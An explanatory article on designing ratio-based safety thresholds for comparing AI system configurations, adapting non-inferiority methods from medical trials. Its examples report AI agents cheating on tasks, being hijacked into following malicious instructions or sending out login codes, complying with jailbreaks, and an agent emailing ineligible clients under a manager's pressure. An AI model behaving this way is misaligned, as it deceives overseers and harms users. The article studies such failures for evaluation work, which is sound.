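# Designing ratio-based safety thresholds for comparing AI system configurations

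## What a ratio-based safety threshold is

A ratio-based safety threshold is a rule for deciding whether a changed AI system is still safe enough to use. The changed system's failure rate must be less than a set multiple of the failure rate of a version that a regulator has already accepted. If the multiple is 1.5 and the accepted version fails in 2 of every 10,000 tests, the changed system must fail in fewer than 3 in every 10,000.

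Such decisions come up often because AI systems change often. A developer may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, give it a new tool, replace the scaffold (the software that feeds a model its tasks and carries out its actions) or loosen a filter that was blocking harmless requests. Any of these can alter how often the system does something dangerous, and a regulator who approved the earlier version then has to decide whether the approval still holds. Developers already make safety claims by comparing models. In September 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as responding more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also has a comparison rule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers need not publish certain summaries for a model that counts as "similarly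 safe or safer", and a ratio can define "similarly" numerically.

Most of the methods come from medicine, where regulators must often judge whether a new treatment is "not unacceptably worse" than one already in use (Schumi and Wittes, 2011, *Through the looking glass*). Doctors may want a slightly less effective drug if it has fewer side effects or a simpler dosing schedule.

### The terms, with numbers

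A *configuration* is a model together with the prompts, tools, scaffold, safeguards and settings it runs with, so the same model with and without a web browser makes two configurations. The *reference* is the configuration the regulator has already accepted, and the *candidate* is the one the developer wants to replace it with. A *run* is one trial of a configuration on one test task, so trying 500 tasks 20 times each makes 10,000 runs. A *failure* is a run whose outcome meets the stated definition of unsafe behaviour, such as an agent deleting files nobody asked it to delete, and it counts as one failure even if the agent deletes a hundred files.

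In the invented example used from here on, the reference configuration fails in 2 of every 10,000 runs and the candidate fails in 4, as the table shows.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | Share of runs in which the reference fails | 2 in 10,000, or 0.02% |
| Risk ratio | Candidate's failure rate divided by the reference's | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |
| Risk difference | Candidate's failure rate minus the reference's | 2 in 10,000, or 0.02 percentage points |
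| Odds ratio | Candidate's odds of failing divided by the reference's | (4 ÷ 9,996) ÷ (2 ÷ 9,998) = 2.0004 |
| Margin | Largest worsening the rule tolerates | A risk ratio of 1.5 |

Odds are failures divided by non-failures. When failures are rare, almost every run is a non-failure, so the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal. They diverge when failures are common. If the reference failed in 40% of runs and the candidate in 60%, the risk ratio would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 2.25, so a rule has to specify which ratio it uses.

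A candidate passes if the ratio of its true failure rate to the baseline's is below the margin. With a baseline rate of 2 in 10,000 and a margin of 1.5, the candidate's true failure rate must be below 3 in 10,000, so the candidate in the table is too dangerous to pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares AI decision models, defines a margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice and requires researchers to fix it before they see the data. Otherwise, someone who has seen a ratio of 1.6 can usually find a reason to choose a margin of 1.7. Margins can also be differences in rates. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) compares "reference and candidate configurations" by the difference in their success rates.

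Statisticians call a candidate *non-inferior* when the evidence shows that it is either no worse than the reference or worse by less than the margin. The European Medicines Agency (2005) cautioned that the word could mislead anyone who took it literally. In the example, a candidate that fails in 2.8 of every 10,000 runs is within the margin, even though it fails 40% more often than the reference.

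All of this concerns true rates, which only an endless series of runs would reveal, but a real test yields only counts. A *confidence interval* is the range of risk ratios reasonably compatible with those counts. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Suppose a laboratory runs each configuration a million times and counts 200 failures for the reference and 220 for the candidate. The observed ratio is 1.10, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.91 to 1.33. The candidate passes because the top of the interval, the *upper confidence bound*, is below the margin, as the test requires.

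### Why three failures against two settle nothing

Few laboratories will run a million trials for every change. Suppose instead that the laboratory runs each configuration 10,000 times and counts 2 failures for the reference and 3 for the candidate. The observed ratio is 1.5, exactly the margin, but these counts are too small to show that the candidate is on the borderline.

The counts don't support that reading. If runs are independent, a candidate exactly as safe as the reference, with a true rate of 2 in 10,000, will show 3 or more failures in about 32% of such tests by chance. A candidate three times as dangerous, with a true rate of 6 in 10,000, will show 3 or fewer in about 15% of tests. A count of 3 therefore doesn't reliably distinguish a candidate that should pass from one that should fail badly.

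The reference's failure count varies just as much. A configuration with a true failure rate of 2 in 10,000 produces exactly 2 failures in only about 27% of tests of this size. In about 14% it produces none, and the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. If a single candidate run had turned out differently, the observed ratio would be 1 (with one fewer failure) or 2 (with one more).

It is the same mistake to rely on a small gap because it looks reassuring. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares tender evaluation by a human working with an AI system to evaluation by two humans. Over 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with the AI system, and the paper concludes that the new process is "no worse (slightly better)" than the old one. If each case counts once, 0.2% of 200 is less than half a case. The new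 process may well be no worse, but a gap that small cannot establish it.

### Relative and absolute limits

A ratio-based threshold is a *relative* limit, because the failure rate that it permits depends on the reference. An *absolute* ceiling is a fixed rate, the same for every configuration. The two can disagree in either direction. Suppose that the ceiling is 5 failures in 10,000 runs and the margin is 1.5:

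- The reference fails in 2 of 10,000 runs and the candidate in 4. The candidate is under the ceiling, but its risk ratio is 2 and it breaks the relative limit.
- The reference fails in 8 of 10,000 runs and the candidate in 9. The risk ratio is about 1.13, comfortably within the margin, and the candidate is well over the ceiling.

The second case shows the main weakness of a relative limit, which is that it does not measure whether the reference was safe enough. A regulator who uses one relies on an earlier decision, made on other grounds, to accept the reference. If that decision was wrong, a new configuration can meet the limit and still be unsafe.

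Frontier AI developers use both kinds of limit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they most often express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards regardless of what earlier models could do. These thresholds are absolute, but they measure what a model can do, not how often it fails. The same paper finds that many organisations increasingly rely on *marginal risk*, the difference in risk from a baseline, and that their baselines vary and include human performance. It warns that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar concern about a "slippery slope" towards accepting progressively more dangerous models. It adds that comparing a new frontier model with every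 other available model is not appropriate, since some widely circulated models lack adequate safeguards and can already cause significant harm.

These are good reasons not to use a relative limit alone, and a regulator can also impose a ceiling. But it is still unclear why anyone would want a relative limit at all, when a ceiling looks simpler and stricter.

### How errors in a test can cancel

The main argument for using a ratio is that failure rates in tests seldom match failure rates in ordinary use, because test designers look for cases likely to cause failures. OpenAI says it built its tests for GPT-5.5 around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's production data to compare the two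 kinds of rate. GPT-5 produced harassing content in response to 24.1% of a set of deliberately hard prompts, about 750 times the rate in ordinary use, which was 32 in every 100,000 replies.

An absolute ceiling on that test rate would mean little unless someone knew the factor of 750. A ratio may be usable without it. Suppose the reference fails at rate *p* in real use and the candidate at rate *q*, and the test multiplies both rates by the same factor *k*. The test rates are then *kp* and *kq*. Because *k* cancels, their ratio is *kq* ÷ *kp* = *q* ÷ *p*, the same as in real use. In the running example, if the test tasks are a hundred times as dangerous as ordinary work, the reference's true failure rate in use is 2 in a million and that of a candidate at the margin is 3 in a million. The ratio is 1.5 both in the test and in real use.

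The argument has a condition: the error must multiply both configurations' rates, and by the same factor. Errors in grading show how easily it can break. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, set out the arithmetic for medical databases, and it carries over directly. Let *r* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the grader catches and *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly marks as failures. Then:

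observed rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose the candidate fails in 6 of 10,000 runs and the reference in 2, a ratio of 3. A grader that catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms will report 4.8 and 1.6 failures, so the ratio is still 3. Missed failures don't change the ratio as long as the grader misses the same share for both configurations. If the grader also flags 10 of every 10,000 harmless runs, it will report about 14.8 and 11.6 failures, and the ratio falls to 1.28. Because the false alarms add to both rates instead of multiplying them, they don't cancel, and a candidate that fails three times as often as the reference appears to be within a margin of 1.5.

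Epidemiologists know this pattern well. Hansen (2024), in *Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes*, considers patients who are in hospital for another reason and happen to test positive for COVID-19. Counting them makes a vaccine that prevents 95% of COVID-19 hospitalisations appear to prevent 87.4%. Hansen recommends a definition that lets in few false cases, even if it misses some real ones. This matters especially for rare AI failures, because even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is five times the baseline rate in the example.

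Perfect grading would not be enough either, because the tasks themselves may raise the two rates by different factors. Williams and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 include two clear examples of this. They simulated deployment by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply.

| | Hard test prompts | Simulated deployment, per 100,000 replies | Real use, per 100,000 replies |
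|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1% to 29.4% (ratio 1.2) | 27.5 to 38.6 (ratio 1.4) | 32.0 to 70.4 (ratio 2.2) |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% to 4.1% (ratio 2.3) | 26.1 to 14.3 (ratio 0.5) | 35.2 to 19.7 (ratio 0.6) |

For harassment, the hard prompts raised GPT-5's rate about 750-fold but GPT-5.1's only about 420-fold, so much of the worsening did not show up in the ratio of their hard-prompt rates. For violent wrongdoing, the hard prompts raised GPT-5.1's rate by the larger factor. A regulator who applied a margin of 1.5 directly to the hard-prompt figures would have allowed the increase in harassment and blocked GPT-5.1 over violent wrongdoing, where it turned out to be safer.

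One possible cause is that OpenAI picked prompts that had drawn misbehaviour from earlier models. Such prompts are likely to be harder for those models than for their successors, which would fit the harassment figures but not the ones for violent wrongdoing. Real use is not a perfectly steady baseline either. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the system prompt.

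The condition comes closer to holding when the tasks resemble real use. Across three successive model changes, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour shifted by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulated deployment got the direction of change right in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did in 7. But matching the direction is a much weaker test than matching the size of the ratio. Even in the simulation, harassment rose by a factor of only 1.4, just inside a margin of 1.5, while in real use it rose by a factor of 2.2.

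## Measuring the change as a ratio or as a difference

A margin can limit either the ratio of two failure rates or the difference between them, and the choice matters most when the baseline rate is very low or very high. If the baseline is 0.1%, a difference margin of 2 percentage points lets the candidate's failure rate rise to almost 2.1%, about 21 times the baseline. A ratio margin of 2 would keep that rate below 0.2%, but if the baseline were 20%, it would let the candidate's rate rise to almost 40%.

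Tests of AI agents produce both situations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, is a public record of how AI models behave in safety tests. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the scores of these four models:

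| Models compared | Cheating rates | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 5.1 | 3.3 points |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | 1.2 | 11.9 points |

If we ignore sampling error, a ratio margin of 1.5 would allow a company to replace Grok 4.7 with Gemini 3.8 Flash but not GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2. A difference margin of 5 points would allow the second replacement but not the first.

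Sampling error affects the ratio more than the difference. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but does not give the number of variants. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. The reported score of 4.1% is not, so there must have been more runs. If there were 500, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated in 4 of them. One more instance of cheating would lower the ratio from 5.1 to 4.1, and one fewer would raise it to 6.8. Either would change the difference by only 0.2 percentage points.

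A ratio alone also doesn't show how common the failures are. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 1.2% against 0.1% or 96% against 8%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for one kind of attack. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the US models. The ratio is about 9, and the 4% baseline is high enough that the difference is 33 percentage points.

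### The case for a ratio

If test tasks multiply both configurations' real-use failure rates, *p* and *q*, by the same factor *k*, the factor cancels in the ratio, but the difference becomes *k* × (*q* − *p*). When failures are a hundred times as frequent in the test as in ordinary work, a gap of 1 failure in 10,000 test runs corresponds to a gap of 1 in a million in real use. A regulator therefore needs to know *k* to set a margin in percentage points, but not to set a ratio. The objection is that the factor often differs between configurations, as it did for OpenAI's hard prompts. But unequal factors distort the difference too, so they are a reason to improve the test tasks rather than to switch from ratios to differences.

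Supporters of ratios also assume that a change multiplies the failure rate by roughly the same amount wherever people use the system. Medicine offers some evidence for this. The US drug regulator, the FDA, says in its 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials that relative effects in cardiovascular studies tend to be steadier than absolute ones when background risk varies. One of its examples is warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. In a trial of high-risk patients, the yearly rate of strokes and similar events was 13.3% on placebo and 4.1% on warfarin. In a trial of lower-risk patients, the rates were 5.0% and 1.8%. The ratios were similar, at 0.31 and 0.37, even though the differences were 9.2 and 3.1 percentage points. The ratios varied more across all six warfarin trials that the FDA lists, from 0.21 to 0.65.

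AI has no comparable record, and some changes probably add failures instead of multiplying them. Suppose a new browsing tool lets attackers hijack an agent in 1 of every 10,000 runs, whatever else the agent does. A configuration that failed in 2 of 10,000 runs would now fail in about 3, and one that failed in 8 would fail in about 9. Both failure rates rise by about 1 in 10,000, but the ratios are about 1.5 and 1.125. A regulator who measured the ratio on the safer configuration would learn little about the other.

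The value judgement that regulators should protect safety improvements also favours ratios. Suppose a developer cuts the baseline from 20 failures in 100,000 runs to 2. A ratio margin of 1.5 then limits the next release to 3 in 100,000. A difference margin of 10 in 100,000 would allow 12, enough to undo more than half of the improvement.

The drawback of this protection is that the rule is strictest for the safest systems. With a margin of 1.5, a candidate fails if it raises the failure rate from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, but passes if it raises the rate from 8 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, which adds 300 times as many failures. Anyone who uses the ratio has to either believe that the first change is worse in some way that the count of extra failures doesn't capture, or accept this result for the sake of a simple rule.

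### The case for a difference

Many people would reject that result because they think each extra failure does the same harm, however common failures already are. Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*, illustrate this view with a treatment whose failure rate rises from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 50%. Either rise means 50 more bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. They add that many investigators would still consider the rise from 5% more important, which can be defended on the grounds that relative effects may carry over better to other outcomes. For AI, a more practical objection is that the argument from equal harm works only with failure rates from real use, because 50 extra failures per 1,000 deliberately hard prompts do not mean 50 extra failures per 1,000 ordinary requests.

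Differences do cope better with false alarms. In the earlier grading example, they pulled the ratio down from 3 to 1.28, but the difference between the observed rates was still 3.2 in 10,000, almost exactly what the grader would have reported with no false alarms at all. In the notation of that example:

observed difference = (*s* − *f*) × (*q* − *p*)

The false-alarm rate, *f*, is small, so it barely affects the difference. A ratio is therefore robust to errors that multiply both rates by the same factor, while a difference is robust to errors that add the same amount to both. The difference has this protection only if the grader raises false alarms equally often for both configurations, which it may not do if the candidate writes in a noticeably different style.

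A difference can also be calculated when the reference never fails, whereas a ratio would require dividing by zero. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available attacks never hijacked the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so a regulator who chose it as the reference on that test could not calculate a ratio for any candidate. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, in one set of tests in the earlier DeepSeek evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts and the leading US model in none. With the US model as the reference, the difference is 48 percentage points, but the ratio is undefined.

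Differences are also easier to average across tasks than ratios. Suppose the candidate and the reference fail in 40% and 4% of runs on one task, and in 10% and 0.5% on another. The ratios are 10 and 20, which average 15, but the ratio of the average failure rates (25% and 2.25%) is about 11. A phrase like "on average, 12 times more likely" could describe either calculation, so a rule that uses a ratio across several tasks has to specify which one to use. The average difference is 22.75 percentage points whether one averages the two differences or subtracts the average failure rates.

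Finally, testing a difference takes fewer runs than testing a ratio. For a baseline rate of 5% and a highest acceptable rate of 10%, Quartagno and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 400 patients per group with a difference margin and 832 with a ratio margin to have a 90% chance of passing a treatment that is truly no worse. Standard large-sample formulas imply that the ratio test needs ((*R* − 1) ÷ ln *R*)² times as many, where *R* is the margin as a ratio. That is about 2.1 times as many at a margin of 2 and 1.5 times at a margin of 1.5. Saving runs is a weak reason to choose a scale, though, because the two margins set the same limit only at the baseline the planners assumed.

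The case for a ratio is stronger than the case for a difference when failures are rare and the tests are much harder than real use, provided the grader raises very few false alarms. When failures are common, or the rates come from real use, a difference is at least as good.

### Failures, successes and odds

A ratio depends on whether it compares failures or successes. If the reference fails in 0.1% of runs and the candidate in 0.2%, the ratio of failure rates is 2, but the ratio of success rates (99.8% to 99.9%) is 0.999. A loose rule can therefore look strict. A requirement that the candidate keep at least 95% of the reference's success rate would let the failure rate rise from 0.1% to about 5.1%, or 51-fold. The difference between two rates is the same size whether they count failures or successes, and only its sign changes.

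The odds ratio is nearly as well behaved. Counting successes turns an odds ratio of 2.002 into its reciprocal, 0.4995, which carries the same information. Odds ratios are common in research because logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. They are related to risk ratios as follows:

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

When failures are rare, both brackets are close to 1, so the two ratios nearly agree. If the baseline fails in 1% of runs and the candidate in 1.5%, the odds ratio is 1.51. At 10% and 15%, it is 1.59, although the ratio of failure rates is 1.5 in both cases. Rare failures in the baseline alone are not enough, because a high failure rate in the candidate makes 1 − *q* small and the odds ratio large.

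CAISI's test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) is an extreme case. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the US reference models responded to 8%. A milder case comes from the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

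| Comparison | Lower and higher rate | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, candidate at the margin | 0.02% and 0.03% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Cheating: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 | 7.8% and 14.1% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Cheating: Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Jailbreaks: US models and DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8% and 94% | 12 | 180 |

With a margin of 1.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash would be an acceptable replacement for Grok 4.7 by the risk ratio but not by the odds ratio. In the running example, the difference between the two ratios would be too small to notice.

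### When the baseline is lower than planned

People usually choose a margin in percentage points with a particular baseline in mind. If the actual baseline is lower, the same margin allows a larger relative increase in risk.

This happened in the SPORTIF V trial. Warfarin works well, but patients on it need regular blood tests and dose changes, while ximelagatran, a newer drug, was taken at a fixed dose. *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* (2005) reports the trial, which compared the two drugs in 3,922 patients. The trial's margin was 2.0 percentage points a year, so ximelagatran would pass if the data ruled out an increase that large in the yearly rate of strokes and of clots elsewhere in the body.

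A margin of 2 percentage points allows the rate to double when the baseline is 2%, and to more than double when the baseline is lower. In the SPORTIF III trial, the rate on warfarin was 2.3% a year, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *SPORTIF III* (2010). Adding 2 points would have raised it to 4.3%, or 1.9 times as high. In its sister trial, SPORTIF V, the rate on warfarin was only 1.2%, so the same margin would have allowed a rate of 3.2%, almost 2.7 times as high.

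Ximelagatran passed, with a rate of 1.6% a year and a 95% interval for the difference of −0.13 to 1.03 points, well below the margin of 2.0. The FDA's guidance reports the same trial's result as a ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The data were therefore compatible with more than twice as many strokes and clots on the new drug, and the upper bound was far above the FDA's ratio margin of 1.378.

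A ratio would still have depended on the reference. The rate on ximelagatran was 1.6% a year in both trials, but the drug appeared about 30% better than warfarin in SPORTIF III and about 39% worse in SPORTIF V because the patients on warfarin fared differently.

Other trials have had the same problem as SPORTIF V. In *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024) found 88 non-inferiority trials, of which 66 used a difference margin. For the 48 eligible comparisons, they converted the margin to a ratio using the baseline the trial investigators had expected, then applied that ratio to the observed baseline. This changed the verdict in 11 comparisons, 10 of them from pass to fail.

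One of the ten was CLASP IID. Its investigators expected events in 25% of the control group and set a margin of 15 percentage points, which would allow a rate of 40%, or 1.6 times the expected rate. Only 4.8% of the control group had events. Adding 15 points to that would allow 19.8%, more than four times the baseline, whereas keeping the ratio of 1.6 would allow only 7.7%, a margin of 2.9 points. The upper confidence bound for the difference was 5.1 points, which was within the original margin but exceeded the recalculated one.

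The exception was OPTIMIZE IDE, where the baseline was 9.5% instead of the expected 6.5%. Keeping the ratio at 1.55 widened the margin from 3.6 points to 5.2 and turned a failure into a pass. A ratio margin allows a larger absolute difference when the reference does badly, and a difference margin allows a larger ratio when the reference does well. The recalculation also assumes that the ratio should stay fixed. It shows how often the choice of scale decides the result, but not which results were right.

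### Margins that move with the baseline

Investigators sometimes notice the problem only after seeing the results. In the ISAR-SAFE trial, described by Quartagno and colleagues, the control group had far fewer events than expected. The new treatment met its difference margin, but the results were also compatible with a threefold increase in risk, so the investigators declined to conclude that it was non-inferior. Their caution was sensible, but a developer could fairly complain if a regulator changed the rule after seeing the results.

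Quartagno and colleagues propose choosing a *non-inferiority frontier* in advance. This curve gives the highest acceptable failure rate for each possible baseline. A fixed ratio and a fixed difference each define a simple frontier. A regulator could also set a separate margin for each range of baselines, but the margin would then jump arbitrarily between ranges. In one illustration by Quartagno and colleagues, moving the observed baseline from 9.9% to 10% changes the margin by 2.5 percentage points.

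They favour a smooth curve that lies between the fixed ratio and the fixed difference. If *L* is the highest acceptable rate and *p* is the baseline, the curve keeps this quantity constant:

arcsin(√*L*) − arcsin(√*p*)

For rare failures, arcsin(√*p*) is almost equal to √*p*, so the rule in effect keeps the gap between the square roots of the baseline and the limit constant. In the running example, the baseline is 2 failures in 10,000 and the limit is 3, so the gap is √3 − √2, or about 0.318. If the baseline turned out to be 0.5, the limit would be (√0.5 + 0.318)², or about 1.05. The table compares the three rules, all in failures per 10,000 runs.

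| Observed baseline | Limit with a fixed ratio of 1.5 | Limit with a fixed difference of 1 | Limit on the arcsine curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 | 9 | 9.9 |

The main advantage of the arcsine curve is that power, the chance that a test passes a candidate that deserves to pass, hardly changes when the baseline differs from the one planned for. Quartagno and colleagues therefore call the curve *power-stabilising*. Power falls with a fixed ratio if the baseline is lower than planned, and with a fixed difference if it is higher, at least for baselines below 50%. The curve also gives a usable limit when the true baseline is zero. In the running example, that limit is about 1 failure in 100,000 runs.

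Square roots may not capture what people care about, but Quartagno and colleagues describe one encouraging case, the OVIVA trial of oral against intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients and would have accepted 10%. In fact, it failed in 12.5% of patients across both groups. A fixed difference would have set the limit at 17.5% and a fixed ratio at 25%. The investigators chose 20%, close to the 19.5% given by the arcsine curve.

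Researchers on another trial, D3, did not adopt the curve. According to *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier*, it would have required 32% more patients. The researchers consulted clinicians and drew their own frontier, with a margin of 5 points at a baseline of 1%, 8 points at 5% and 10 points at 9% or above. Those margins allow rates up to 6, 2.6 and about 2.1 times the baselines of 1%, 5% and 9%. Like the arcsine curve, the D3 frontier allows larger multiples at lower baselines. But its lowest baseline was fifty times the one in the running example, and the outcome was the return of a virus, so the clinicians' judgements are weak evidence for what multiple to accept for a rare and dangerous AI failure.

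A moving margin also creates a statistical problem, because a test only estimates the baseline. Quartagno and colleagues simulated a procedure that changes the margin only when the observed baseline is far enough from the expected one. A candidate exactly on the frontier should pass no more than 2.5% of the time. With difference margins, such candidates passed up to 4% or 5% of the time when the baseline was below 4%. With ratio margins, they passed less than 2.5% of the time.

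A likely explanation is that, on the difference scale, a reference that happens to fail unusually often helps the candidate in two ways: it shrinks the measured difference and increases the permitted difference. On the ratio scale, the measured ratio also shrinks, but so does the permitted ratio. Quartagno and colleagues were able to control the error on the difference scale by requiring stronger evidence, which reduced power somewhat. Their simulations covered baselines from 0.5% to 20%, so a regulator would need new simulations for a baseline of 0.02%.

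### From rates to numbers of harms

Neither scale takes account of how much people use a system. If a configuration handles *N* requests, the reference fails at rate *p* in real use and the risk ratio is *R*, then:

extra failures = *N* × *p* × (*R* − 1)

According to Ticong, DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on the platform OpenRouter in its first four weeks. Suppose a service of that size runs the reference from the running example, each query counts as one run, and the failure rate in real use is 2 in a million. The reference would fail about 195 times in four weeks, and a candidate at the margin of 1.5 would fail about 293 times, or 98 more. On an office tool with 100,000 queries, the same ratio of 1.5 would raise the expected number of failures from 0.2 to 0.3.

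A regulator could calculate the largest acceptable ratio from the number of extra failures it will tolerate, *H*, as 1 + *H* ÷ (*N* × *p*). If *H* is 100 over four weeks, the limit is about 1.5 for the service with 97.5 million queries and 1.05 for one with a billion. For a service with 10 million queries, the limit is 6, which few regulators would accept for a dangerous failure. The calculation is therefore more useful for tightening the margin on a widely used system than for loosening it on a small one.

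A release can also change how much a system is used. If a new configuration fails half as often but attracts four times as much use, it will cause twice as many failures and still pass any margin on the ratio or difference between failure rates. A regulator can combine a ratio with a ceiling on the failure rate, but the ceiling would not prevent this unless the regulator lowered it as use grew.

The regulator needs the failure rate in real use to count harms, but not to calculate a ratio. In the running example, failures are a hundred times as common in the tests as in ordinary work. Multiplying the test rate of 2 in 10,000 by 97.5 million queries would therefore predict 19,500 failures from the reference in four weeks, when the true figure is about 195.

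## Which failures and which test runs are counted

Two laboratories can test the same pair of configurations correctly and still report different risk ratios because they chose different tasks, defined failure differently or excluded different runs. A regulator who sets a margin of 1.5 therefore also has to specify which ratio it applies to.

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*. The idea became standard in medicine through ICH E9(R1), a guideline that an international council of drug regulators and companies completed in 2019. The US version, the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), defines an estimand as a "precise description of the treatment effect reflecting the clinical question". Researchers should define the estimand before they choose their data and methods, or they will end up choosing the question to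 fit whatever data is convenient to collect.

An estimand has five parts, and each has a counterpart in AI testing. The least familiar part is the rule for handling *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and either change what a measurement means or make it impossible to take, as when a patient switches drugs or dies.

| Part of the estimand | In a drug trial | In a comparison of AI configurations |
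|---|---|---|
| Treatments | The new drug and the old one | The candidate and the reference, with their prompts, tools and settings |
| Population | The patients who would take the drug | The test tasks, and how much each kind counts |
| Outcome | For example, a stroke within a year | The definition of failure |
| Intercurrent events | A patient stops or switches treatment | A run crashes, times out or returns something unreadable |
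| Summary | For example, a ratio of yearly rates | The risk ratio, and the method of averaging |

In the running example, a complete estimand might be the share of the candidate's runs that delete a file without permission, divided by the same share for the reference. Both shares would cover the same 500 named coding tasks, weighted equally, and a crashed run would count as a failure only if its log contained a deletion.

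The FDA warns that changing the estimand partway through a trial can make the results less credible. But Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) report in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* that drug companies have complained that regulators themselves agreed to one estimand, asked for another during the review and then gave the later one more weight.

### The definition of failure

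The same runs can make a candidate look harmless or dangerous, depending on what counts as a failure. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose AI agent emailed quarterly updates to clients. The agent was supposed to write only to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. One system prompt listed these conditions, and a vaguer one described the agent only as helping with client communications. In each of the 15 runs per prompt, a simulated manager sent the agent six increasingly insistent messages asking it to add recipients.

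| Definition of failure | Detailed prompt | Vague prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for ineligible people | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs | 1 |
| The agent emails ineligible people | 4 of 15 runs | 13 of 15 runs | 3.25 |

Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the second ratio precisely, but sampling doesn't explain the difference between the two definitions' results, because both were applied to the same runs. Under the first definition, the vague prompt could not have come out worse, because the configuration it was compared with failed in every run. That definition is still reasonable, because some searches returned more than 200 ineligible people, which left the agent one step away from contacting them. A regulator could reasonably set a separate limit for each kind of failure.

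Voroshilov also blamed some of the agent's emails on errors in the firm's records and did not count them against the agent. Even without pressure from the manager, the agent emailed between one and five people per run whose eligibility was uncertain because duplicate records contradicted each other. Counting these emails would probably have pushed the ratio of 3.25 towards 1, since they would occur with either prompt.

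### Six models and three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, borrowed several methods from clinical trials to find out whether models are as safe inside a scaffold as they are on their own. The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each faced 2,617 test questions in four configurations:

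- **Direct:** the model receives the question and answers it.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for belief in common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that look dangerous.

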